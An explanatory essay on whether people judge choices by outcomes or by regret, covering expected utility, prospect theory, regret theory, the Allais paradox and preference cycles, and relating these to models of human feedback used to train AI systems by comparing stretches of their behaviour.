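# Do people judge choices by outcomes or by regret? The evidence and its use in modelling human feedback

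## Three ways to score a choice

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, under uncertainty. In its standard account, an option's value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed an alternative, regret theory, and David Bell and Peter Fishburn published versions of it in the same year. In this theory, people also consider what the rejected option would have given them, and the prospect of finding out that they chose wrongly affects their choice. Expected utility theory and prospect theory (the best-known psychological account of risky choice) are both outcome-only theories, meaning that the value of the chosen option does not depend on the rejected one.

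A related disagreement has since come up in machine learning. Developers often train an AI system by showing people two stretches of its behaviour and asking which is better. To learn from the answers, they have to assume what people respond to, and the two main candidates are the reward the system collected and the quality of its decisions. Researchers in this field measure poor decision quality by a quantity they also call regret. It differs from the economists' regret, as a small gamble can show.

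### A safe action and a risky one

A player can choose a safe option worth 0 points or bet on a fair coin toss that either wins 11 points or loses 10. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses these numbers in a proof about reward learning.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides a decision problem into acts, states and outcomes, and illustrates them with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. The acts are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. The states are rain and no rain, which the decision-maker does not control. The outcomes are getting wet, staying dry, and staying dry but carrying an unwieldy umbrella. A state of the world is one way the uncertainty could turn out, and it determines the outcome of every available act, including those not taken. The coin gives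 two states, one in which the gamble would win and one in which it would lose, and one of them holds even if the player acts safely.

The expected value of an action is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For the risky action, this is half of 11 plus half of −10, or 0.5. The safe action has an expected value of 0, so the risky action is better by half a point on average, even though it loses half the time.

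Whether an average gain of half a point justifies the gamble depends on what the points measure. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to a person, and it need not be proportional to money. Suppose the points are dollars and a player's utility rises with the logarithm of her wealth, so that each doubling adds the same utility. If she has $100, the gamble leaves her with $111 or $90, and she does slightly better to refuse it. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the amounts, and 111 × 90 is 9,990, while 100 × 100 is 10,000. With $110 she would be indifferent, and with more she should accept. In what follows, the points already measure utility, so the risky action is the better decision.

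A preference is a ranking of options, not a feeling about them. Expected utility theory holds that people do, or should, rank gambles by their expected utility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals.

Two actions and two states make four cases, and there are three sensible ways to score each of them.

| Case | Outcome received | Received minus forgone | Shortfall from the best decision |
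|---|---|---|---|
| Safe; the gamble would have won | 0 | −11 | 0.5 |
| Safe; the gamble would have lost | 0 | +10 | 0.5 |
| Risky; the gamble wins | 11 | +11 | 0 |
| Risky; the gamble loses | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The outcome score is the player's actual payoff. The comparison score compares that payoff with the forgone outcome, meaning what the rejected action would have given in the state that actually occurred. A safe player who sees the coin fall on the winning side has missed 11 points, so the regret is 11. A gambler who loses has a regret of 10, because the safe action would have lost nothing. In the other two cases, the player did better than the rejected action would have done, so there is no regret. The decision-quality score is the expected value the player gave up by not taking the best available action. It is 0.5 for the safe action and 0 for the risky one, however the coin falls.

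These scores rank the cases differently. If a gambler lost and a safe player would have won, the safe player scores higher on outcome, with 0 against −10. She scores slightly lower on comparison, because she missed out on 11 while the gambler is only 10 worse off than with the safe choice. She also scores lower on decision quality. If the gamble she refused would have lost instead, she scores higher than the losing gambler on both outcome and comparison, and lower only on decision quality.

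If two players choose the safe option and the coin lands differently for each, both still receive 0. Only their comparison scores differ, by 21 points. An experimenter can therefore test whether forgone outcomes matter to people by keeping the choice and the payoff the same and varying only what the rejected option would have paid.

Much of this disagreement disappears when we average regret over the coin flip. The safe action has an average regret of 5.5 (11 half the time, otherwise nothing) and the risky action has an average of 5. This half-point difference equals the difference in expected value. The two differences are equal for any pair of options, so someone who weighted regrets in proportion to their size would choose as an expected-value maximiser does. Regret theory predicts different choices only because it includes regret aversion, the tendency to give one large regret more weight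 than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

### Two quantities with one name

When economists and psychologists write about regret, they mostly mean the comparison score. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* describes the sense of loss a person feels on discovering afterwards that another alternative would have been better. A person can also anticipate that loss and give up some money to avoid it.

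Knox and colleagues use "regret" for the decision-quality score. In machine learning, an agent is a system that acts step by step and receives a numerical reward at each step. The sum of the rewards is its return, and a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Regret is the expected return an agent loses by not acting as the best policy would. Knox and colleagues defined it so that an optimal action has zero regret even when it ends badly, and a suboptimal action has positive regret even when it ends well. They give the example of buying a lottery ticket. Someone whose ticket wins has no regret in Bell's sense but still made a poor decision, assuming as usual that the ticket cost more than it was worth on average.

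The economists' regret can also be undefined where the decision-quality score is not. In the formal version of the gamble that Knox and colleagues analyse, the agent can only act safely, gamble and win, or gamble and lose. The model includes no coin toss when the agent acts safely, so it doesn't specify what the gamble would have yielded. With no forgone outcome to compare with the 0 points, the economists' regret is undefined for the safe action. The decision-quality score needs only the probabilities, so it is still 0.5.

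So evidence for one kind of regret is not automatically evidence for the other. If an experiment shows that people avoid options that might leave them knowing they missed a prize, that supports the economists' theory but leaves open whether a person watching an AI system would rate it lower for an overcautious move. If observers approve of the risky action even after it has lost, that fits the idea that they respond to decision quality and counts against the idea that they respond to forgone outcomes, because the losing gamble has a regret of 0 in the machine-learning sense and 10 in the economists' sense.

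Not all technical authors use "regret" as Knox and colleagues do. *Regret Equals Covariance* (2026), a paper on optimisation under uncertainty, compares a decision with the one somebody would have made if they had known the true costs in advance. In the coin example, that person would gamble only when the gamble was going to win, and would average 5.5 points. A player without foresight can average at most 0.5, so even the right decision has an average regret of 5 by this measure. The paper also warns against confusing its measure with the "counterfactual regret" of game theory, which has little in common with it beyond comparing what happened with an alternative.

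The everyday word "regret" also has more than one meaning. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) summarises work by the psychologists Marcel Zeelenberg and Rik Pieters, who distinguish outcome regret, which comes from dissatisfaction with a result, from process regret, which comes from having decided badly. Process regret seems closer to machine-learning regret, but the two can differ. Someone who decides carelessly but still picks the best option can feel process regret, even though their machine-learning regret is zero.

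### Choosing, feeling and rating

The studies also differ in what they ask people to do. In some, people choose for themselves before they know the outcome. In others, they rate how satisfied they feel afterwards. In a third group, they judge how good someone else's decision was. One person could, without contradiction, choose by expected value, feel wretched when the gamble loses, and still tell a friend who lost the same bet that she was right to take it.

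*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a decision, and experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant the outcome is to live through. The two can differ, partly because people make systematic errors when they look back on an episode, and these errors can lead them to prefer an option that is plainly worse than another on offer. So a report of strong regret after a loss does not show that the person took regret into account when choosing, or will do so next time.

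Rating differs from both. In Baron and Hershey's experiments (*Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, 1988), participants judged the quality of the thinking behind other people's decisions. In one case, a man can have $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which has an expected value of $240. Participants knew everything relevant that he knew, and they also knew how the gamble had turned out or would have turned out. They had no money at stake and nothing of their own to regret. Baron and Hershey argue that information the man lacked when he chose is irrelevant to the quality of his decision. Studies of what people choose for themselves cannot settle whether people can ignore such information when they judge someone else's decision.

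Regret theory is primarily about how people make choices, whereas the machine-learning models are about how people rate an AI system's behaviours. These raters neither receive the system's rewards nor bear its losses.

### Where the views part

Outcome-only theories and regret theory make different predictions when the same payoffs fall in different states. The safe action cannot reveal this, because it pays 0 whatever happens. Three gambles on the roll of a die can:

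| Gamble | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Each gamble gives an equal chance of 0, 5 and 10, so an outcome-only theory values them equally. A regret-averse person, however, prefers A to B, because picking B risks a regret of 10 on a roll of 5 or 6, while picking A risks a regret of only 5, on any other roll. By the same reasoning she prefers C to A, although C has the same payoffs and chances as B. A pairing effect is a change of choice caused only by which outcomes share a state. Checking whether people show one is among the most direct tests of regret theory.

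For the same table, regret theory also predicts that our regret-averse person will choose B over C. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most theories of rational choice rule out such a cycle because they require transitivity, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If people's choices form cycles in the direction that regret aversion implies, that is a serious problem for outcome-only theories, and if they don't, it is a serious problem for regret theory.

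Feedback is another point of division. Suppose the player in the coin example knows that nobody will toss the coin unless she gambles. She can then act safely and never find out that she missed 11 points, which ought to make the safe action more attractive to anyone who dreads regret. If she is going to see the coin either way, that shelter is gone. Nothing about the payoffs has changed, so an outcome-only theory predicts no change in her choice. (The man in Baron and Hershey's case learns the result of the gamble whether he takes it or not.)

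When judging a finished decision, an onlooker who cared only about decision quality would give the lucky and the unlucky gambler the same mark. One swayed by results would give the loser a lower mark. Onlookers swayed by forgone outcomes would think better of a safe player if they learned that the gamble would have lost.

People's basis for judging is least clear when they compare stretches of an AI system's behaviour. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) points out that most training methods assume people tend to favour the stretch that collected more reward. Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people favour the stretch with less regret in the machine-learning sense, though they suspected that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the way of asking can influence which they use. Hatgis-Kessell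 and colleagues varied the training, the wording of the question and the information on display, and each shifted people's answers in at least some conditions, so part of what a developer measures may be the effect of the interface. The field has not settled on a model either. *SP3O* (2026), a recent method for learning from such comparisons, uses one between the two, arguing that a sum of rewards leaves out the situation in which a stretch ends, while the regret model requires people to estimate how far each action fell short of the best one.

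## The outcome view: each option is valued on its own

In an outcome-only theory, judging a choice by outcomes means weighing everything that might happen, with its probability, before the result is known, rather than looking at how the choice turned out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes expected utility theory as an account of how to choose when you are not sure which outcome will result. By this standard, a player who takes the coin bet in the opening example and loses has not chosen badly.

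### The formula and what it requires

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli considered a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds a dollar to the expected payoff (half of $2, a quarter of $4), so the expected payoff is infinite. Bernoulli believed that most people would pay only a small sum to play. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, traces expected utility theory to this puzzle: Bernoulli concluded that people weigh the utility of money, not the money itself. If an option q gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its value is

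V(q) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u is the utility of each outcome. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to any other option.

Economists took little interest in the formula until 1947, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that it follows from a few requirements on preferences. In Starmer's presentation, the first is that a person can rank any two options and that her rankings are transitive, so all the options fall into a single order from worst to best. The next, continuity, is that if she prefers q to r and r to s, some gamble between q and s must be exactly as good to her as r. Together these requirements guarantee that a number can represent the value of each option.

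Independence is the most important remaining axiom. If someone prefers q to r, it requires her to prefer a gamble that gives q with some probability and s otherwise to the same gamble with r in place of q. The argument is that if the gamble gives s, her choice made no difference, and if it doesn't, she gets q or r, and she prefers q. Under Leonard Savage's version, the sure-thing principle, someone comparing two options should ignore the states of the world in which both give the same thing.

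Many people find these requirements appealing as rules for choosing well, whether or not people actually follow them. Philosophers have also defended them with money-pump arguments, in which a person who violates a requirement can end up paying to return to where she started. Gustafsson (2022) constructs one for each axiom of the theory.

### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. Mongin (2017) argues that Allais meant it as an argument about what it is rational to choose, and that decision theorists began in the late 1970s to use it as an empirical refutation of independence. Allais's prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, which later experimenters changed to $1 million and $5 million.

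In the first problem, a person chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, she chooses between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and either gamble otherwise pays nothing. Many people take the certain million in the first problem and the chance of $5 million in the second. In an early experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, 17 of 29 participants made both of these choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017).

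A lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will win, can produce all four options:

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First problem, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First problem, risky | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
| Second problem, safe | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second problem, risky | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

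Within each problem, the safe and risky options pay the same on tickets 1 to 89. Without that column, the two problems are identical.

The same step works as a subtraction. Set the utility of nothing at 0. Someone who prefers the safe option in the first problem must have

u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million) + 0.89 u($1 million).

Taking 0.89 u($1 million) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1 million) > 0.10 u($5 million).

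But to prefer the risky option in the second problem she must have

0.10 u($5 million) > 0.11 u($1 million).

No utilities satisfy both, whatever her attitude to risk. Expected utility theory allows her to play safe both times or gamble both times, and if she is exactly indifferent, she can choose either option each time.

Allais also described the common ratio effect. In a later version, people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and then between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. Many switch from the smaller prize to the larger one. The second choice offers the same prizes at a quarter of the original probabilities, which divides both expected utilities by four and so cannot change which is greater.

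### Explaining Allais without the rejected option

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky designed prospect theory to account for choices like these. It differs from expected utility in two ways. People value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and they weight each outcome by a number that can differ from its probability. In Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) description, each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and losing a dollar matters more than gaining one.

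A change of reference point can reverse a choice. Starmer recounts an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described as saving 200 people for certain or a one-third chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When another group read the same options described as 400 deaths for certain or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, only 22% chose it.

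The probability weights largely explain the choices in the Allais problem. As an illustration, a 10% chance might have a weight of 0.19, an 11% chance 0.20, a 99% chance 0.91 and certainty 1. Going from 99% to certainty adds 0.09, while going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.01. If $1 million has a value of 1 and $5 million a value of 1.3, the safe option in the first problem is worth 1. The gamble has a 10% chance of paying $5 million, weighted 0.19, and a 99% chance of paying at least $1 million, weighted 0.91, which leaves a weight of 0.72 for the $1 million prize. The gamble is therefore worth 0.19 × 1.3 + 0.72, or 0.967, and the person chooses the safe option. In the second problem, the risky option is worth 0.247 and the safe one 0.20, so she gambles. With the same values and unweighted probabilities, she would gamble both times (1.02 against 1, then 0.13 against 0.11).

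Prospect theory permits the Allais answers but does not require them. If $5 million were worth twice as much to her as $1 million, she would take the risk in both problems even with these weights. Either way, the calculation for the gamble does not use the fact that the other option was a certain million, because the reference point is her present position. If the certain million became the reference point, winning nothing would count as losing a million. The gamble's value would then depend on the other option, and prospect theory would no longer be an outcome-only theory.

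Even a theory based on feelings can leave out the rejected option. David Bell, and Loomes and Sugden, followed their regret theories with theories of disappointment, in which a person compares what she gets with what she expected from the option she chose. Getting nothing is a severe disappointment if she chose a gamble that gives $1 million or more 99% of the time, but it is close to what she expected if she chose a 10% chance of $5 million. This difference can produce the Allais answers too, whereas regret theory attributes them to the thought of ending up with nothing after turning down a certain million. We cannot tell from the answers alone whether people care about forgone outcomes.

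### How solid is the Allais effect?

The typical Allais answers depend heavily on how experimenters ask the question. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is fragile. It is most likely to appear when the prizes are very large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the highest. It tends to reverse when the gamble's best and worst outcomes are equally likely. Presentation also matters. In John Conlisk's 1989 study, 44% of participants gave the Allais answers to the basic version and 7% gave the opposite combination. When Conlisk presented the same prizes as a gamble in three steps, 11% gave the Allais answers and 17% gave the opposite combination.

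Across the experiments with hypothetical prizes, Blavatskyy and colleagues found about three Allais patterns for every reversed one, but with real money the reversed pattern was slightly more common. Real payments tend to be small, so we cannot tell from this comparison alone how much of the difference comes from paying people and how much from the smaller prizes. In both groups of experiments, most participants chose consistently with expected utility, which suggests that the theory describes many ordinary choices better than the Allais paradox implies.

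Researchers also disagree about the role of noise, meaning that people sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose each option's expected utility comes with a random error of the same typical size. In the common ratio problem, the utility gap between the options is only a quarter as large in the second choice as in the first, so errors reverse people's preferences more often and the answers move closer to an even split. The share choosing the smaller, likelier prize could then fall from 80% to 60% even if everyone's underlying preferences fitted expected utility.

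To get around this, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024, *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*) had 900 participants value the gambles instead of choosing between them, and found no systematic common ratio preference. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026, *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*) reply that noise can bias valuations too. They propose counting an effect only when the majority choice changes, since the kind of noise just described can pull a majority towards 50% but not past it. By this test, 41% of 143 earlier experiments show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse. In the 2024 data, however, the effect and its reverse each appear in only 10% of cases, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid agree with McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues that the choice of prizes and probabilities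 affects the result.

*Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive study of those choices so far, testing 2,102 people on 20 combinations of probabilities. Both of Allais's effects appeared close to the classic numbers. Across much of the rest of the range, the common ratio effect was modest, the effect in the million-dollar problem reversed, and people liked mixtures of a safe option and a risky one better than either alone. This pattern contradicts expected utility and its leading rivals, but it doesn't show that people compare options state by state. McGranaghan and colleagues instead propose a model called "upside potential", in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against the value of the likely winnings, and so still value each gamble on its own.

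*Risk and Rationality* (Bruhin, Manai and Santos-Pinto, 2021) suggests that any account in which people value each option on its own is incomplete. The study used Allais problems, varied how the two options' payoffs lined up, and found that both probability weighting and the other option on offer influenced choices.

### Why the pairing of outcomes should not matter

Expected utility theory and prospect theory treat the Allais paradox differently, but in both, two options with the same outcomes and the same probabilities are equally good. For example, the dice gambles A, B and C differ only in which rolls pay which prize. In expected utility theory, each is worth (u(0) + u(5) + u(10))/3. Prospect theory replaces the probabilities with weights, but it uses the same weights for all three gambles, so both theories predict indifference.

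Savage's theory includes states but still reaches this conclusion. It represents an option as a rule that assigns an outcome to every state, so it records which outcomes of two options occur in the same state. Savage proved that a person whose preferences meet his requirements can ignore that information and rank options by their probabilities and outcomes alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "State Neutrality". Many of the theories economists developed in response to Allais gave up independence but kept this property.

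The intuitive defence of this view is that a person receives the outcome of only one option. If the die shows 5, someone who chose B gets nothing, whether A would have paid 10 or 0. That difference could influence her choice only if she cared about money she was never going to receive.

The outcome view is also practical for economists. If each option has a value of its own, a person's preferences reduce to one list of numbers. An economist can estimate these numbers from some choices and use them to predict others, including choices between options the person has never compared. Economists can also use them to ask whether a policy makes people better off by their own standards. Starmer writes that many economists regard a function that assigns such values as the natural starting point for any theory of choice. John Harsanyi went further and applied expected utility to the choice between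 whole societies. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, explains that Harsanyi assumed rational people maximise expected utility and concluded that they would prefer utilitarian social arrangements.

Using choices to measure welfare requires a way to tell preferences from mistakes. Savage wrote that in reversing one of his own preferences he had "corrected an error". Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, gave survey respondents a similar chance to reconsider by showing them their inconsistent choices.

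Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people want to follow the axioms. Participants could let a rule, such as transitivity or independence, make a choice for them. About 85% accepted the standard rules, while about 10% accepted deliberately unappealing opposites. When participants then broke a rule they had accepted, they changed their choices to fit it in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In most of the remaining cases, they left the conflict unresolved. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) weakens the case for treating violations as errors. In its experiment, which used a modified method, acceptance ranged from about 40% to over 80%, depending on the rule, and nearly 70% of the violations with a clear interpretation were intentional.

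A defender of expected utility can also accept that regret matters and count it as part of the outcome. The Allais choices contradict expected utility only if "nothing" is the same outcome in both problems. If winning nothing is worse after refusing a certain million, the two outcomes need different utilities, and the subtraction that produces the contradiction is no longer valid. But the gamble's value then depends on what the person turned down to take it, so an economist cannot use the same value for it in every choice.

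## Regret theory: options are valued against what was given up

In Loomes and Sugden's 1982 theory, people anticipate regret and rejoicing when they choose. Rejoicing here means the pleasure of finding that the rejected option would have given less.

### From regret to a rule for choosing

The theory starts with choiceless utility, c(x), which is the utility a person would get from an outcome x if it simply happened to her. When she has chosen one option, receives x and misses out on y, her modified utility is

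c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y))

The function R is positive when the chosen option turns out better than the rejected one would have, negative when it turns out worse, and zero when the two outcomes are equally good.

Suppose that in some state of the world one option pays x and the other pays y. Choosing the first gives her c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y)), and choosing the second gives her c(y) + R(c(y) − c(x)). If z stands for c(x) − c(y), the first option beats the second in that state by

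Q(z) = z + R(z) − R(−z)

She does not know which state will occur, so she weights the Q of each state by its probability. She prefers the first option when

p₁Q(c(x₁) − c(y₁)) + p₂Q(c(x₂) − c(y₂)) + … + pₙQ(c(xₙ) − c(yₙ)) > 0

Herweg and Müller (2019) point out in *Regret Theory and Salience Theory* that people perceive these probabilities correctly in regret theory but distort them in prospect theory. Swapping the two options changes the sign of Q but not its size, so Q(−z) = −Q(z) and Q(0) = 0. A state in which both options pay the same therefore adds nothing to the sum.

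In the coin example, regret in proportion to the gap did not change which option was better. In the formula, if regret and rejoicing are both proportional to the gap, then R(z) = kz and Q(z) = (1 + 2k)z. The sum is then 1 + 2k times the difference between the two options' expected choiceless utilities, so the chooser ranks options by expected utility however large k is. Someone who feels regret in proportion to the gap but never rejoices has Q(z) = (1 + k)z, so she also ranks options by expected utility.

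The predictions change when Q is convex for positive gaps, so it gets steeper as the gap widens. A gap of 2 then counts for more than two gaps of 1, a property called regret aversion. In *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010) express this as a condition on R, which must be concave, and less so as z rises. Large regrets then hurt disproportionately, while rejoicing levels off more gradually.

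The simplest example is Q(z) = z|z|, which squares the gap and keeps its sign. Suppose a person's choiceless utility equals dollars, and she can buy a $1 lottery ticket with a 1% chance of paying $100. Compared with not buying, she ends up $99 ahead 1% of the time and $1 behind 99% of the time. The sum is 0.01 × 9,801 − 0.99 × 1 = 97.02, which is positive, so she buys the ticket. She would also pay $1 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $100, because the gaps and probabilities are the same. In expected utility theory, someone whose utility curve bends the same way throughout would refuse one or the other at these prices. Herweg and Müller list this combination of gambling and insuring among the behaviours that regret theory can explain.

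### Bell's and Fishburn's versions

David Bell independently arrived at the same formula. According to Bleichrodt and colleagues, he understood c as a measure of how strongly a person prefers one amount to another, while Loomes and Sugden understood it as the utility a person would get from an outcome if she received it without choosing it.

Peter Fishburn's version is more abstract. It assigns a number φ(p, q) to every pair of gambles, and the person prefers p to q when the number is positive. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* sets out two properties of φ. Exchanging the gambles reverses the sign, so φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), and φ is linear in each gamble separately. The gambles are lists of outcomes and probabilities, without states, so the formula compares every outcome of one gamble with every outcome of the other, as if the two were independent. It allows cyclic preferences but cannot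 produce a pairing effect. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) added states to the theory. Its rule compares two acts in each state and weights the result by that state's probability.

Loomes and Sugden later generalised their own formula. In place of Q they used any function Ψ(x, y) of the outcome received and the outcome missed. Herweg and Müller give the conditions on it:

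- Ψ(x, y) = −Ψ(y, x), so one option's advantage is the other's disadvantage.
- Ψ(x, y) is positive exactly when x is better than y.
- Ψ(x, y) rises as x improves.
- If x is better than y and y is better than z, then Ψ(x, z) is greater than Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z). This is regret aversion again.

Expected utility theory is the special case in which Ψ(x, y) is simply u(x) − u(y).

Regret theory gives up transitivity but still obeys Savage's sure-thing principle, because a state in which both options give the same outcome adds nothing to the sum used to compare them. *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) derives this kind of theory from Savage's axioms by weakening the ordering axiom and adding a dominance principle that Savage had not listed separately. *Correlation Made Simple* (Lanzani, 2023) starts from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and similarly concludes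 that transitivity is the one to relax if choices are to depend on which outcomes occur together.

Regret theory still satisfies a weaker form of transitivity. If one option pays at least as much as another in every state and more in at least one, anyone who prefers the poorer option to some third option must also prefer the richer one to that third option. Enrico Diecidue and Jeeva Somasundaram showed in 2017 that this condition, together with four others, is equivalent to the formula with Q, except that Q need not be convex. Three of the others are that people can compare any two options, that they like getting more in any state, and that their preferences don't jump when payoffs change slightly. The fourth is trade-off consistency, which requires that if two pairs of payoffs exactly offset the same difference in one choice, they offset the same difference as each other in every choice.

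### Three gambles in a cycle

Consider three gambles over three equally likely states, with payoffs that already measure choiceless utility:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

As with the dice gambles, outcome-only theories value all three equally. With Q(z) = z|z|, regret theory gives:

| Comparison | Gap in each state | Q in each state | Average |
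|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | −1, −1, +2 | −1, −1, +4 | +2/3 |
| B against C | −1, +2, −1 | −1, +4, −1 | +2/3 |
| C against A | +2, −1, −1 | +4, −1, −1 | +2/3 |

She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In each comparison, her preferred option is slightly worse in two states and much better in the third.

Squaring is only a convenience. Each average is one third of Q(2) − 2Q(1), which is positive for anyone who is regret averse. If Q is linear, each average is zero and the person is indifferent. If two small regrets weigh more than one large one, the cycle reverses.

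The theory cannot give A a value of its own, because A's average modified utility depends on which option she gave up. Let R(z) = z|z|/2, which adds z to Q but leaves the averages in the table unchanged, because the gaps in each row sum to zero. If she picks A over B, she gets 1 while missing 2, 2 while missing 3, or 3 while missing 1. These outcomes are worth 0.5, 1.5 and 5, an average of about 2.33. If she picks A over C, she gets 1 while missing 3, 2 while missing 1, or 3 while missing 2. These are worth −1, 2.5 and 3.5, an average of about 1.67.

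Savage also proposed a rule called minimax regret, which is easy to confuse with regret theory. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, regardless of probabilities. It selects A over B because A can fall short of B by at most 1, while B can fall short of A by at most 2. It would still select A if state 3 had a one-in-a-million chance. In regret theory with Q(z) = z|z|, she prefers A only if the chance of state 3 is more than one in five.

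### The Allais problem, with and without shared states

The standard wording of the Allais problem doesn't specify whether the two options are separate lotteries or pay out on the same draw, and regret theory predicts the usual answers in only one of these cases.

Suppose first that they are separate. Let c have the values from the prospect theory example (0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 1.3 for $5 million), and let Q(z) = z|z|. In the first problem, the certain million beats the gamble by 1 with a probability of 0.01 and falls short by 0.3 with a probability of 0.10. The sum is 0.01 × 1 − 0.10 × 0.09, or 0.001, so she takes the certain million, though only just. In the second problem, the 11% chance of $1 million and the 10% chance of $5 million can combine in four ways:

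| Result of the two lotteries | Probability | Contribution in favour of the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Both win | 0.011 | 0.011 × 0.09 = +0.001 |
| Only the safer one wins | 0.099 | −0.099 × 1 = −0.099 |
| Only the riskier one wins | 0.089 | 0.089 × 1.69 = +0.150 |
| Neither wins | 0.801 | 0 |

The contributions sum to about 0.052, so this time she gambles. She has given Allais's answers without misjudging any probability.

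Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, derived a general condition for these answers. Write a for the step in choiceless utility from nothing to $1 million and b for the step from $1 million to $5 million. Playing safe in the first problem requires

0.01 Q(a) − 0.10 Q(b) > 0

and gambling in the second requires

0.089 Q(a + b) + 0.011 Q(b) − 0.099 Q(a) > 0.

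Adding the two inequalities and dividing by 0.089 leaves

Q(a + b) > Q(a) + Q(b).

Her regret at missing $5 million and getting nothing must therefore be greater than the two smaller regrets combined. Regret aversion is thus necessary for the usual answers but not sufficient, because the first inequality also requires a to be larger than b. If she is only slightly regret averse but strongly prefers the certain million, she will play safe in both problems.

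Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan combined one form of Q with a logarithmic utility function and found that someone who starts with more than about $21,000 gambles both times, so the paradox disappears. Only the size of the prizes relative to her starting money matters in their example, so smaller prizes have the same effect as more starting money. This fits the finding that the paradox is most common with very large sums.

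Now suppose that one draw decides both options, as in the lottery with 100 tickets. In each problem the gap on tickets 1 to 89 is zero, so those tickets drop out. The other 11 tickets pay the same in both problems, so the sum in favour of the safer option is

0.01 Q(a) − 0.10 Q(b)

each time. With the numbers above it is 0.001, and she plays safe in both problems. No choice of c or Q can produce a reversal here. Lanzani (2019), in *Axiomatic Salience*, points out that prospect theory cannot explain a difference between the two versions, because each option's outcomes and probabilities are the same in both.

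Regret theory treats Allais's common ratio effect in the same way. If choiceless utility equals the payoff in thousands of dollars, the certain $3,000 is favoured over the 80% chance of $4,000 by 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.0. If the 25% chance of $3,000 and the 20% chance of $4,000 are separate lotteries, the larger prize is favoured by 0.15 × 16 + 0.05 × 1 − 0.20 × 9, or 0.65, so she switches. If instead both prizes depend on the same draw from 100 tickets, with $4,000 paid on tickets 1 to 20 and $3,000 on tickets 1 to 25, she does not switch, because the smaller prize is favoured by 0.05 × 9 − 0.20 × 1, or 0.25, a quarter of its lead in the first choice.

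Experimenters have to be careful about what participants think they are choosing between. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan cite evidence that most people choose consistently with expected utility when they see Allais's options split into columns, with the common outcome in its own column. They conclude that these people were not using regret theory, since the lotteries are still independent and only the layout has changed. But if participants took the columns to be shared states, regret theory also predicts consistent choices.

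At a 1952 colloquium in Paris, Allais and Savage disagreed about independence and the sure-thing principle. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that, on this analysis, their dispute could instead be about transitivity and about whether only an act's outcomes and their probabilities should matter.

### Preference reversals

In a preference reversal, a person chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet she turned down. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the pattern in 1971. Typically, one bet offers a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. People tend to choose the first but ask for more money for the second.

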